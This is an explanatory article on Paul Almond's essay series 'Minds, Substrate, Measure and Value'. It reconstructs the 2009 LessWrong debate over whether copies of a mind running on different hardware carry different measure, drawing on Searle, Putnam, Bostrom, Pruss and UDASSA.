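# Paul Almond's "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value"

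## The essays, their author and the question they ask

"Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value" is a series of seven essays on the philosophy of mind by Paul Almond, an independent writer and former programmer. Almond asked whether a mind that can run on different hardware counts more or less depending on the hardware, and he answered that it does. In his view, a mind can exist to a greater or lesser degree, which depends partly on the physical system that runs it. He published the essays on his own website, and readers disputed them with him on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

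The question arises once someone treats a mind as something like a program. A program can run on two machines at once, and its owner can pause, duplicate or move it. Nobody can do this to a person with an ordinary brain, so the usual practice of counting one person per body gives little guidance. Someone who learns that several computers are running her mind may well wonder which of them she should expect to be, and whether a large machine and a small one deserve equal weight. Almond thought that such puzzles, taken together, allow only one sort of view about minds and reality if the probabilities are to stay coherent. He wanted to reach this view with as few postulates as possible, and admitted that some of the conclusions made him uncomfortable.

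### Almond and the seven parts

The LessWrong discussion began on 29 May 2009 with *Taking Occam Seriously*, a short post by forum member steven0461. Almond noticed the visitors in his site logs, traced them to the discussion and joined the comments as PaulUK. When another member, Carl Shulman, asked who Paul Almond was, Almond replied that he was "just someone who has an interest in these issues". He wrote in a private capacity, had no university post, and had worked as a programmer and computing teacher. He thought one website called him an independent researcher, "which means, I suppose, that I write articles".

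That website was Machines Like Us, a popular science site that ran from 2006 to 2016. In *Interviews*, its publisher, Nason, dates an interview with Almond to 30 June 2007 and gives his field as artificial intelligence. Almond later interviewed John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough to make a mind, and the site published their conversation on 15 March 2009. Searle's arguments come up repeatedly in the dispute over the essays.

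Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, keeps an index of archived copies of Almond's work on his site Reducing Suffering. It gives the seven titles as follows:

1. Substrate Dependence
2. Extra Information About Substrate Dependence
3. The Problem of Arbitrariness of Interpretation
4. The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View
5. Cryptic Ontology
6. Further Justification
7. Convergence on the Mathematical Universe

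These seven essays are all that the index lists under consciousness, but they are a small part of what Almond wrote. The same index has a nineteen-part series on how to build a general AI, six essays on Occam's razor, thirteen pieces on atheism and four on Searle. Almond did not withdraw an article when he changed his mind. He said in the LessWrong thread that each one recorded what he thought when he wrote it, and that he might at most add a note afterwards. He was discussing an essay on why space has three dimensions, which he no longer found convincing. This series took years to finish, so its early parts may not match his later opinions.

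The index has no dates, so the chronology has to come from remarks on the forum. steven0461 explained that he had linked only to Part 3 because it contained links to Parts 1 and 2, so all three were online by the end of May 2009. Almond later returned to the thread under a new username, PaulAlmond. He wrote that he had left the series alone for a while and was now working on Part 4, which would address objections, including some from LessWrong members. He hoped Part 5 would extend the discussion from minds to cosmology. LessWrong shows this comment's age only in years, which places it about a year after the rest of the thread, probably in 2010.

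In another comment from around that time, Almond said that Part 4 was coming after "a long delay [years!]". If he meant the plural literally, Part 3 dates from 2008 or earlier. He was still adding to the site in this period, since he cited two new decision theory essays of his own there with an access date of 9 October 2010. Parts 4 to 7 therefore date from between about 2010 and 2013, when, according to Tomasik, the site went offline. The end of 2012 is a likelier limit, since most of the usable archived copies date from around 2012 or before.

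Almond's plan changed. He had meant to cover cosmology in Part 5, but it is in the title of Part 4, and no title mentions objections. He may still have answered his critics in Part 4 or a later part, but the titles don't show whether he did.

The series appears under two names, so it helps to search for both. Tomasik's index lists it as "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value", while Almond called it "Minds, Measure, Substrate and Value" at least twice on LessWrong.

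The account below draws on comments and replies from a 2009 thread in which people argued with Almond, not on the text of the seven essays. Almond had published only Parts 1 to 3 by then, and the commenters mentioned much of what is in them. Part 1 has thought experiments about combining computers, Part 2 replies to objections, and Part 3 discusses Searle's claim that a wall could count as running a word processor. For the four later parts, the thread has only Almond's remarks about where the argument was going.

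### The usual question about substrate

A substrate is the physical system in which something exists or runs. For a mind, it may be a brain or, if computers can have minds, a computer. In their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, the philosophers Pober and Schwitzgebel introduce the idea with household objects. A cup can be glass or ceramic, and a hard drive can store its data magnetically, optically or in solid-state circuits. Not every material works, though, since a cup cannot be made of air.

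The essays use this to define a scale. A property is completely substrate dependent if only one kind of physical thing could have it, and completely substrate independent if anything at all could. Properties in between are substrate flexible to varying degrees. Where a property falls depends partly on how finely it is described. For example, many materials could fit the description "corkscrew", but very few could fit "corkscrew of molded plastic in exactly this shape".

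Most of the philosophical argument has been about where minds belong on this scale. Functionalists put them near the independent end. They hold that a state is a thought or a pain because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Hilary Putnam argued for this position in the 1960s, but the label "substrate independence" came into use only after 2000, according to *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. On the other side, Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block have argued that nobody is likely to reproduce human cognitive function exactly in a different material, and so presumably not human consciousness either.

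Pober and Schwitzgebel largely accept that criticism and argue instead from life on other planets. Their first premise is that the universe, over its whole history, contains at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. This is a modest assumption, since the observable universe has about a trillion galaxies and a thousand species would be only one per billion galaxies. A recent survey of scientists gave a median estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. The second premise is that these species differ substantially in chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but thousands of other sets would have worked about as well, and organisms in a world with sulfuric acid in place of water might make wide use of silicon. The third premise is that some of these chemically different species are conscious.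 Pober and Schwitzgebel support it with a Copernican principle, arguing that it would be strange luck if, among so many sophisticated species, only humans and the few that share their chemistry had experiences. It follows that consciousness can occur in substantially different substrates.

The argument depends mostly on the Copernican premise, which someone convinced that consciousness needs Earth's biochemistry will reject. If the argument works, it shows that some sort of consciousness exists in some other sort of material. Almond needs more than this, because his cases involve one particular mind, yours, running on several computers. In Pober and Schwitzgebel's terms, that is a very finely specified property. Such properties tolerate the least change of material, and they are where Pober and Schwitzgebel concede most to Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block. The universe could be full of conscious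 aliens even if no computer ever runs a copy of a human being. Almond assumes from the start that computers can run such copies, and in his thought experiments he asks the reader to imagine having proof of it.

Almond had little sympathy for theories that consciousness requires a special material. When a LessWrong commenter insisted that it needs the right kind of physical system, Almond replied that this was close to Searle's position, since imposing requirements on the substrate is "all that Searle does really". He told someone else that their claim assumed a lot about how specific a substrate consciousness needs, and that this assumption was "far from obvious".

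Almond called his first essay "Substrate Dependence", but he used the phrase in his own sense. Pober and Schwitzgebel use dependence to describe which materials could have a mind at all, whereas Almond meant that the way a mind is implemented affects how much that mind exists. A mind can be substrate independent in their sense and dependent in his, and Almond held an extreme version of this view. He accepted that almost any object runs almost any program under a contrived enough interpretation, which makes minds about as independent of their material as they can be. He then relied on differences in how much minds exist to keep this from being absurd. Pober and Schwitzgebel's account also has degrees, but they measure the range of materials that will do. Their argument leaves open whether a mind that could run on many kinds of machine would exist just as fully on all of them.

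### Simulations, copies and measure

Almond did not think the line between a simulation and the real thing was as clear as everyday speech suggests. A real cat is an arrangement of matter, and so is whatever goes on inside a computer that simulates a cat. He suggested that people feel simulations are less real partly because programmers can alter them, rewind them or repeat them exactly. But manufacturers made computers malleable and predictable because that is how people use them. They could build analogue machines that never ran the same simulation twice, though few people would buy them. Almond also did not think a simulation was less real because someone could switch it off. A nuclear weapon can destroy the organisation of the ordinary world and leave the matter, much as switching off a computer ends the simulation and leaves the computer.

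These comparisons remove some bad reasons for dismissing a simulated mind. They don't show that such a mind has experiences, because two things can be equally easy to destroy and still differ in whether they feel anything. Readers have to accept Almond's starting assumption on that point, at least for the sake of argument.

In this debate, a copy is one of several runs of the same mind program on different hardware. The LessWrong essay *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* gives a strict definition of the purest case, in which the copies have no physical influence on one another but never diverge, because they are deterministic and share the same algorithms and inputs. In the essay's example, a superhuman being named Omega appears to all of humanity and announces that they live in a simulation, one of 100 identical copies scattered across the real universe. Omega makes the announcement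 in all 100 at the same moment, and nobody inside can tell from what they see or remember which copy they are in.

Almond used the idea of measure to argue that the hundred need not all get the same weight. In mathematics, a measure assigns sizes to sets, including sets too large to count one by one. Physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics use the word for the share of the total that belongs to each branch of the universe. Almond accepted that interpretation and described a splitting world as the same wavefunction "sliced more thinly", with the measure divided among the slices. He used the word similarly for minds, to mean a weight for how much a mind exists and so how strongly you should expect to be that mind.

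His own example, from steven0461's thread, is short. Suppose you could exist in one of two ways, one with measure X and the other with measure 0.001X. You should then think it more likely that you are in the first situation. Almond did not work out a figure, but the natural rule is to divide each measure by the total:

P(first) = X / (X + 0.001X) = 1 / 1.001 ≈ 0.999

So you would be about 99.9 per cent confident of the first situation. The size of X does not affect the result, which fits Almond's remark that there are no absolute numbers here and that one should think in terms of density. He said it is almost as if there were more minds in one situation than in the other.

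A reader called loqi pointed out that a mind with low measure, which exists "less", would notice no difference. Almond agreed, saying that measure matters statistically but has no effect on what the experience is like. He also allowed that a mind's measure could fall enormously without the mind feeling any different afterwards. But if nobody can feel measure, nobody can check it by introspection, and the case for it has to rest entirely on its effect on probabilities.

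The claim that you should expect to be where your measure is greater seemed tautological to loqi, who also thought that measure would have to be relative to some set of observers. The claim is indeed tautological if "more measure" just means "more likely to be you". It has content only if something physical fixes the measure of a mind beforehand. Almond thought that a mind's measure was fixed by the share of all possible procedures for reading a physical system that would find the mind in it.

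Almond claims that two machines can run the same mind, with the same experiences, and still differ in how strongly you should expect to be on each. He stated the thesis of the series in a comment to LessWrong readers: "copies cannot be considered equally, without regard to substrate".

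## Counting copies and combining computers

In Part 1, Almond imagined that several machines were running your mind at once. He asked, "How likely is it that you are in Computer A, B or C?", which loqi quoted back to him in steven0461's thread. loqi also quoted the principle Almond drew from such cases, that an implementation of you is more likely to be causing your experiences the more redundancy it has. Redundancy means extra parts that do the same work, such as two circuits that perform each step together when one would be enough.

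The thread contains the question and the principle but not the steps between them. The steps below are a reconstruction based on Almond's remark that one could combine many machines running the same simulation and see how this affects the probabilities.

### Joining two machines

Suppose computers A, B and C run exactly the same simulation of you on the same kind of hardware. Nothing you can see or remember favours any of them, so it is natural to assign a probability of one third to being in each. An engineer now connects every component of A to the matching component of B, making a single machine in which every part is duplicated. A and B were already in step, so no signal changes and the simulation carries on as before.

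Someone who counts machines now finds two, and so puts the chance that you are in C at one half. The chance has gone up from a third because of wiring that made no difference to any computation. It is also hard to say when it went up. The engineer may have made a million connections, and there is no good reason to pick one of them as the connection that turned two machines into one.

The alternative is to leave C at one third and give the joined machine two thirds. Almond's principle supports this, since the joined machine has more redundancy than C. But a factory could have built the same doubled machine from scratch, and that machine would also get two thirds. So even if two computers each run the same program once, you should expect more strongly to be on the one with more duplicated hardware, which is substrate dependence in Almond's sense.

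Merging copies can also make expectations inconsistent over time. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, considers a lottery player who arranges for a computer to make many copies of him if he wins and to merge them soon afterwards. If each copy adds weight, he should expect to be a winner five seconds after the draw. If merging cancels the extra weight, he should expect to be a loser after fifteen seconds, even though anyone who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen. Almond's principle would avoid this if merging meant wiring the copies together, because the joined machine would keep their combined weight, but not if it meant switching off all the copies except one.

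### A billion red balls and one blue

loqi's first objection was that the question about A, B and C has no meaning while the simulations are identical. Almond answered that he had dealt with this in Part 2, and that one could easily let slightly different things happen in different simulations. He gave an example. You are in a virtual reality and about to open a box. A billion identical simulations of you will find a red ball, and one other simulation will find a blue ball. Each runs on its own computer, and you don't know which situation you are in. Suppose also that the computers are all alike.

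Someone who counts copies divides the red ones by the total:

P(red) = 1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,001 ≈ 0.999999999

The odds are a billion to one on red. Almond agreed that you should think red more likely, but he knew that some people would say 50/50. They think copies don't count, so there are only two programs here, and running one of them a billion times doesn't change the odds.

He made three replies to this. He called the first simply "sensitivity", since loqi had already read about it under objection 9 in Part 2. Judging by loqi's description, the idea is that if only different programs count, trivial differences between programs matter enormously. Suppose a technician changes one irrelevant detail in one red simulation. There are now two red programs and one blue, so the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With k different red programs, it is k/(k + 1). Once the technician has made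 a different tiny change to every copy, without anyone inside noticing, the odds are back to a billion to one in favor of red.

Almond's second reply was that it is hard to say where a program starts and ends. Any physical system is trivially a simulation of itself, so the room around a computer could count as part of the program, and no two rooms are exactly alike. His third reply was that the hardware also differs. One computer may represent a binary digit with 11.964 volts in a switch, while another represents the same digit with 11.985 volts. Anyone who calls the two programs identical is already interpreting the voltages as digits, and Almond thought this was just the interpretation people happen to prefer.

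These two replies are weaker than the first. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2004) points out that a range of voltages can stand for the same digital state, and he finds it implausible that every physical influence on a mind changes its state. When Deng Xiaoping waved his arm in his bedroom, he exerted a tiny gravitational pull on other people's brains, but he did not change what they were thinking. loqi similarly complained that Almond's standard would rule out identity except between "excruciatingly" detailed physical states.

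A defender of 50/50 can therefore count different experiences and ignore differences between programs. Voltages and rooms then don't matter, because they don't affect what anyone experiences. The probability is still sensitive to small details, but less so. If one of the red balls has a visible speck of dust on it, there are two possible red-ball experiences and one blue, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. This is strange but not contradictory, and it didn't bother loqi.

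Almond's point about vague boundaries can also be used against the billion-to-one answer. *The Ethics of Copying Conscious States and the Many Worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies view", on which the number of physical copies of an experience cannot matter because it is not well defined. Almond started from a similar difficulty and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The 50/50 answer loses its basis if there is no fact about whether two programs are the same. But if there is also no fact about how many copies exist, the billion-to-one answer needs something better than a count to support it.

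### Whether you are in only one of them

loqi was not really defending 50/50. That answer made sense to loqi only as a default for mutually exclusive possibilities when there is no relevant information, and loqi doubted that the possibilities were exclusive. A mind has no geographical location, only its implementations do. If the same mind is in A, B and C, there is nothing to divide the probability between. The same applies to someone who is about to undergo copying. Some of her successors will see red and at least one will see blue, so if all of them are "her", she is certain to see both.

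Almond answered by moving the question to after the copying. Someone has already copied you and proved it to you, and you are one of the software versions but don't know which. Nobody then has to work out which successors are really the original person's. loqi admitted that this version addressed the issue more precisely but was still unconvinced. The versions have the same experiences until the box opens, so loqi would not identify with just one of them and would still expect to see both balls.

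Almond's revised case does not fully answer loqi's objection that identical runs share a single mind, because it assumes that each run has its own occupant who can ask "which one am I?" It would help Almond if the engineers also tossed a coin to decide whether the red-ball simulations have grey walls and the blue-ball one green walls, or the other way round. If you then looked up and saw grey, you would no longer share your experiences with anyone behind green walls, and everyone behind grey walls would go on to see the same colour of ball.

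The possibilities are now exclusive, but the original disagreement remains. If copies count, you should be almost certain of red, because far more copies see grey when the red-ball simulations have the grey walls. If copies don't count, there is only one grey experience however the coin landed, so seeing grey is no evidence of how it landed and the chance of red is 50/50. Almond can avoid the problem of location, but he needs a separate reason to think that the number of copies matters.

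Almond tried to give such a reason with an example about switching machines off. In it, you know that you are running on a billion identical machines and that someone is about to turn off 90 per cent of them. Almond thought this could become an important issue for you, and compared it to quantum suicide, in which a person who believes in many worlds sets up a device that kills him in most branches and expects to carry on in the others. loqi thought the cases differed because quantum suicide leaves behind a world you used to live in, while the switch-off leaves a hundred million machines running the same experiences in the same virtual surroundings. All that changes is that you could find fewer encodings of yourself. The example will worry only people who already think they might be in one of the machines to be switched off. Almond also imagined a visitor logging in from outside and asked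 how likely you would be to meet the visitor. loqi thought this was the same as the ball case, with both outcomes certain to happen.

*Duplication versus Probability* offers some support for loqi. On that essay's view, copies that cannot distinguish their positions are in effect the same agent. In its example, a lever makes one copy at first and a million copies five seconds later. It is unclear how anyone should revise their probability of being a particular copy during those five seconds.

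Without such probabilities, though, someone who is certain of seeing both colours has no odds to bet with and needs another rule for deciding what to do. loqi still anticipated future experiences, but all of them at once. The most drastic option Yudkowsky considers is to deny that you can meaningfully anticipate waking up tomorrow as yourself rather than as Britney Spears. A commenter under *The Anthropic Trilemma*, who had been thinking about copying and probability since 1997, suspected that anticipation itself was the problem. The commenter saw it as an evolutionary adaptation that will become maladaptive once people can copy and merge minds.

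### Bostrom's duplicated brains

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gives a better reason to think that numbers matter. He considers two brains in the same physical state. He defines Duplication as the thesis that the brains produce two experiences, which feel the same but are numerically distinct, and Unification as the thesis that both produce one and the same experience.

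His argument about evidence starts from the possibility that the universe is infinite, in which case random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin, but somewhere deceived observers read 3.1. If the true temperature is 2.7, vastly more observers read 2.7 than 3.1, which is why our reading is evidence for 2.7. On Unification, however, each exact experience occurs only once, no matter how many brains have it. There are presumably as many possible ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 as of 2.7, so the two readings would be equally common whatever the true temperature, and our reading would not be evidence of that temperature.

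This is the same problem as in the example of the coin and the grey walls, applied to the whole universe. People who say that copies don't count have to explain how anyone learns from observation in a universe that contains every observation. Bostrom accepts that they might find another explanation but thinks it would be less natural. He adds that, if Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

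So Bostrom agrees with Almond about separate machines but not about combined ones. He starts with one computer made of copper wire and divides it in two, the reverse of what the engineer did to A and B. He imagines a plane running along the middle of each wire, slides a thin sheet of insulation into it, and then moves the two halves apart. The second mind must appear when the insulation goes in, because an imaginary plane changes nothing and moving the halves apart changes nothing important once they work independently. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to its own inputs.

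For the same reason, Bostrom denies that redundancy adds experience. He imagines doubling every basic component of a computer and merging each pair's outputs before the next step. The result still has one mind, because a single logic gate does far too little to produce an experience by itself, and no larger part of the circuit works independently. By this standard, the machine that the engineer made from A and B has one mind, and your chance of being in C does rise to one half.

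The number of minds does not have to rise suddenly either. Bostrom also considers an insulator that lets signals across at random with probability P. There is one computer when P = 1 and there are two when P = 0. He thinks there may be a fractional number of minds in between. To argue for such fractions, he imagines a single computer whose gates give the right output only 99 per cent of the time, but which by luck makes no mistakes during one run. If an engineer gradually made the gates less reliable, until their outputs were pure chance, there would be no natural point at which a lucky run stopped producing any experience. Bostrom concludes that a machine might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind, and that its experience would feel exactly the same as a whole mind's.

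This is close to Almond's thesis, but for Bostrom the amount of mind depends on reliability and independence, and redundancy can help only indirectly, by making a machine more reliable. Bostrom's view exposes a gap in the argument from combining computers, at least as reconstructed here. A jump in probability at one particular wire would be arbitrary, and Almond's principle avoids it by keeping the joined machine's probability at two thirds. But a gradual fall to one half as the insulation gets thinner would avoid the jump just as well, so Almond needs a further argument for keeping the probability at two thirds.

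### How many minds are in two machines?

Pruss used a similar construction against functionalism. He imagines a mind, A, and an exact duplicate, A*, far away. He pairs each component of A with its twin in A* and treats the pair as one component. A pair is in a given state when both members are, and it counts as broken if they ever differ. The pairs interact just as the components of A do, so they form a third system with the same organisation. Functionalists think that is enough for a mind, so they seem committed to there being three minds where there should be two. If they reply that one mind cannot contain another, Pruss thinks they may end up with only one. He considers both results absurd. If someone objects that each pair is merely two separate things, he offers to tie the inputs and outputs of A and A* together, which should not create a new mind either.

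Pruss also has a version with chips, in which he doubles every chip and wire in an electronic mind, paints one set red and the other blue, and slices through the junctions until the red and blue circuits touch only at their connections to the outside world. He sees no non-arbitrary answer to how many junctions he must cut before there are two minds. He rejects the idea that the second mind comes into existence by degrees, because it could be thinking about general relativity exactly as well as the first, and he says it either thinks those thoughts or does not think at all. But this assumes that a partial mind would have to think less well than a whole one, and Bostrom's 0.85 of a mind understands general relativity as well as a whole mind does.

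The pairing is harder to dismiss. Pruss stopped at pairs, but the same method works for groups of any size. If A, B and C run the same simulation, they contain seven systems that run it: each machine alone, each pair, and all three together. In general, n copies contain 2^n − 1 such systems. Suppose that ten machines lead to a red ball and one to a blue. The chance of red is 10/11 if we count machines, but 1,023/1,024 if we count systems. The ten red machines form 1,023 systems and the blue machine forms one, while any group that mixes the colours stops working as one system when the boxes open.

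Most people will want to leave out the overlapping groups, or at least give them very little weight. That requires a rule for which ways of dividing up the hardware count as minds and how much each one counts. Almond counted all of them and tried to weight each mind by how easily a program could find it.

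## Finding a mind in a physical system, and measure as the answer

### Searle's wall

Part 3 discusses Searle's example of the wall behind him running WordStar, an early word processor. The wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program's steps. A big enough wall would then be running every program, including any that a brain runs. Replying to a LessWrong commenter who made a similar argument, Almond pointed out that Searle calls this "universal realizability". Searle used it against the idea that minds are programs, arguing that whether a wall runs WordStar depends on how someone chooses to describe the wall, while whether a person is conscious does not depend on anyone's description.

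In steven0461's thread, the commenter gjm noted that Hilary Putnam had published a clearer and more rigorous version of Searle's argument two years before Searle did, in *Representation and Reality*. Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

A small example shows the method. Suppose someone records the exact state of a wall once a second. The molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement, so every record is different and she can give each one any label she likes.

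| Second | State of the wall | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | red | 3 |
| 2 | w2 | green | 2 |
| 3 | w3 | amber | 1 |
| 4 | w4 | red | 0 |

Under the first interpretation the wall has run a simple traffic-light program, and under the second it has counted down from three. With enough records and labels, the wall could go through the states of WordStar or of a simulated brain. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Almond says that even a single electron would be enough, given a complex enough interpretation. Tomasik doubts this, because people usually require each state of a computation to have its own physical state.

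The programmer Hal Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, described the problem as a conflict between three claims that all seem true: that which program a system runs is a matter of interpretation, that running the right program creates a conscious mind, and that whether a conscious mind exists is an objective matter. Searle rejects the second claim. Finney leaned towards rejecting the first, by measuring how complicated an interpretation has to be. Einstein's consciousness maps onto Einstein's brain quite simply, but mapping it onto Finney's sofa takes an elaborate scheme. Finney admitted that this only measures how "forced" an interpretation is, so which minds exist would still be somewhat fuzzy.

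Almond accepted the fuzziness. He took universal realizability "at face value", so he thought the wall really contains the minds, each with its own measure.

### A mind that encrypts itself

Almond's case against a yes-or-no answer rests on a thought experiment from the thread. A mind runs in a virtual reality, and the two form one software package. The mind encrypts itself in an endless series of steps, each of which makes it slightly harder to tell that a mind is there. Almond asked when the mind ceases to exist. He thought it was arbitrary to say that this happens when the program needed to find the mind is as long as the mind's own program. Anyone who says instead that the mind gradually becomes "partial" has to explain what its experience is like as the encryption gets more extreme.

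Almond answered that the experience stays the same but its measure falls, because a smaller proportion of all possible finding algorithms will find the mind. In the passages Tomasik quotes, Almond reasons that if a short program can extract an algorithm from a physical system, many other programs should extract it too, whereas an algorithm that takes a very long program to extract will turn up rarely.

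There are infinitely many possible programs, so defining a proportion of them requires a rule for weighting them. Almond gave no formula in the thread. A standard rule gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, the chance of spelling it out with L tosses of a fair coin.

This rule can illustrate a new version of the ball case, which Almond had not yet written up in an essay. One simulation of you will find a red ball and another will find a blue one. Someone makes the blue-ball simulation slightly harder to find, asks which colour you expect, and repeats this again and again. Suppose that finding the red-ball mind now takes 100 bits and finding the blue-ball mind takes 110, and ignore all longer programs:

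P(red) / P(blue) = 2^−100 / 2^−110 = 2^10 = 1,024

The odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of red, and each extra bit doubles them. With a gap of 30 bits, they are about a billion to one, the same as if there were a billion red-ball simulations and one blue-ball simulation, all equally easy to find.

Almond used the case to challenge anyone who thinks the harder mind is only partial. If they never rule it out but think it less and less likely, they already agree with him. If they rule it out at some stage, they must justify the cut-off. He added that 50/50 is right only when the two situations are exactly alike, which never happens with real machines.

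That last step needs more support. Someone could say that both simulations contain a mind, that neither mind notices how hard it is to find, and that the odds therefore stay at 50/50. This reply is coherent for two computers, but it fails if universal realizability is true, because every wall then contains infinitely many candidates for being you, and they can't all have equal shares of a total probability of one. Some must have less weight than others, and it is natural to give less weight to those that require a more complex interpretation. So the ball case supports Almond mainly for readers who already accept what he says about the wall.

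For those readers, the weighting settles two remaining questions about the combined computers. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify one machine. Specifying a particular pair takes about 40, so Pruss's overlapping pairs each get about a millionth of the weight of a single machine and hardly affect the count. When an engineer joins computers A and B, a program can read the mind from either half. There are therefore two short finding programs for every one that works on C, so the joined machine keeps its probability of two thirds.

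### Does the interpreter do the work?

SilasBarta, a commenter who had read Part 3, did not see why the wall was a problem. Anyone can match random motion to WordStar, he said, but the interpreter they need is so complex that it is itself the algorithm, and the wall is just background noise. He added that an interpretation of random motion has to keep growing, while the monitor, keyboard and graphics card that interpret a PC do not get more complex as the PC runs. The table above, for example, needs a new row for every second.

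Almond replied that the hidden program could come from structure in some other object, not only from randomness, even if nobody would normally describe that object as running the program. He also asked why growth should matter. If we only want to say that a computation ran for ten seconds, one fixed interpretation is enough, however complex it is, and we may not care what happens afterwards.

The ten-second reply does not answer the objection. Although the wall's table is fixed once the ten seconds are over, a table for five seconds would have been half as long, while the PC's interpreter would have been the same length for either. To show why this matters, Tomasik points out that if a model of a dog's brain shows its thirst signals firing, you can predict that the dog will soon go to its water bowl. Finding the same signals in a wall under a contrived interpretation tells you nothing about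 where the molecules will go next.

Almond's point about structure is better. Between the PC and the wall there could be a machine whose interpretation needs one small correction an hour, so the growth of an interpretation also comes in degrees and gives no obvious cut-off. Almond can even use the objection in his measure. If an interpretation needs one more bit at every step, its weight halves each time, and after 100 steps it has fallen by a factor of about 10^30. This gives SilasBarta most of what he wanted, since minds in walls would count for almost nothing. An awkward side effect, which Tomasik noticed in his own version of the idea, is that computations lasting only a few steps get far more weight than long ones, because even a contrived interpretation of them is short.

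SilasBarta's second test was whether the interpreter is longer than the algorithm it finds. He complained that Part 3 dealt only with limits on an interpreter's absolute length. steven0461 thought the new test still involved an unreasonable jump, and Almond agreed. Almond imagined a mind whose program is 10^21 bits long, and asked whether it could be conscious if a program of 10^21 bits can find it, but cease to exist if the finder needs one more bit.

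SilasBarta answered with Occam's razor. If you need 10^21 + 1 bits to extract a program of 10^21 bits that you already know, the better explanation is that you wrote your finder one bit too long, not that you discovered a natural instance of the program. He argued that the point of saying something implements an algorithm is that you no longer have to run it yourself, and asked what Almond would think of a computer sold on condition that the buyer checks every answer by hand.

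Almond said he would want his money back, but he would also want it back if the checking took 10^21 − 1 bits, or far fewer. Nothing changes suddenly at 10^21 bits, so anyone who treats that length as special has to postulate that it is. He also read Occam's razor differently, as a limit on what we accept as existing intrinsically, not on how much exists altogether. He therefore did not think it counted against the many-worlds interpretation.

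He was right about the buyer, but a length of 10^21 is less arbitrary than he suggested. At about that length, the finder can contain the mind's program and run it without using the wall. The interpretation therefore never has to be much longer than this, and by then the physical object contributes nothing.

SilasBarta also proposed using mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, to judge whether a system implements an algorithm. If learning what the wall does tells you something about the algorithm's results, the wall is at least a partial implementation. Almond said he had considered this approach in "1990something" and thought it correct then. He gave it up because a brain also needs a finding algorithm, though a much simpler one, and he asked SilasBarta whether that made him "not all there".

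The two positions are closer than they look. In terms of program length, the mutual information between an object and a mind is the number of bits by which using the object shortens a program that produces the mind. A computer running the mind saves an enormous number of bits, while a wall saves roughly none. Under the 2^−L rule, each bit saved doubles the mind's weight. SilasBarta could therefore count only the weight that an object adds to what the mind would have if the program did not use the object. This added weight falls smoothly to zero as the number of bits saved falls, so no mind vanishes because of a single bit, and the wall still ends up with no minds. Almond's argument against cut-offs does not apply to this version, so he would have had to reject it on other grounds, such as his view that every interpretation finds something real.

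### Who does the finding?

Almond said that measure matters because there are "more ways to find you" in some situations than in others, and loqi asked, "More ways for who to find you?" An observer too far away for light from the wall to reach them could not find anything in it, whatever algorithm they used. If a mind encrypts itself but gives the key to a few friends, its existence seems to depend on whether the finder has the key.

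Almond was considering all possible algorithms, whether or not anyone runs them, and he said that a mind's connections to the outside world did not interest him much. That deals with the case of the distant observer, but he doesn't specify what the algorithms take as input. The case of the shared key depends on this, because algorithms that read only the encrypted computer must work without the key, while those that read the whole universe can search for it.

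An older theory takes the second option. In a mailing-list message, *possibilities for I and Q*, the programmer Wei Dai (1998) suggested weighting each moment of an observer's experience by what is now usually called the universal distribution. This gives a string of bits the probability that a general-purpose computer would print it when running a random program. The theory became known as UDASSA, after the universal distribution and the "absolute self-selection assumption", which is that you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all such moments. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer, as Almond's finding algorithm does. In another message, *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), Finney remarked that Dai's approach violates the usual premise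 that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of. His remark came ten years before the LessWrong thread and describes something close to substrate dependence in Almond's sense.

*UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, applies the theory to a more extreme version of loqi's shared key. Someone simulates your brain using a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and hides the only key in another galaxy. According to the page, the only reduction in your measure comes from the extra information needed to locate the key. Even if someone destroys the key, the finding program can locate it at a time when it existed. A brick wall is different because no key to it ever existed.

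The finder may not even need the key. A short program could try every possible key and stop when the result looks orderly. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect the program's length. Under the 2^−L rule, then, ordinary encryption makes a mind slow to find without greatly reducing its measure. Almond's self-encrypting mind would have to scramble itself with a random key about as long as its own data for its measure to fall in the way he described.

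Another odd result of letting the finder read the whole universe is that your measure would change as you walked around a park. According to the wiki page, a person near an easily described landmark takes fewer bits to locate, and so has more measure than someone farther away. Almond could avoid this by giving the finder one computer at a time, but he would then have to say where the computer stops and the room begins, and he had told loqi himself that such boundaries are hard to draw.

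### The choice of language

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Finney saw that this could let someone "cook the books" by designing a measuring device so peculiar that his couch maps very simply onto Einstein's brain. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a fixed limit on how much longer programs need to be in one than in the other, so theorists often ignore the choice. But the limit can be large, which matters when comparing two particular minds. In the ball example, a language that shortens the blue-ball finder from 110 bits to 90 and leaves the red one at 100 changes the odds from 1,024 to 1 in favor of red to 1,024 to 1 in favor of blue.

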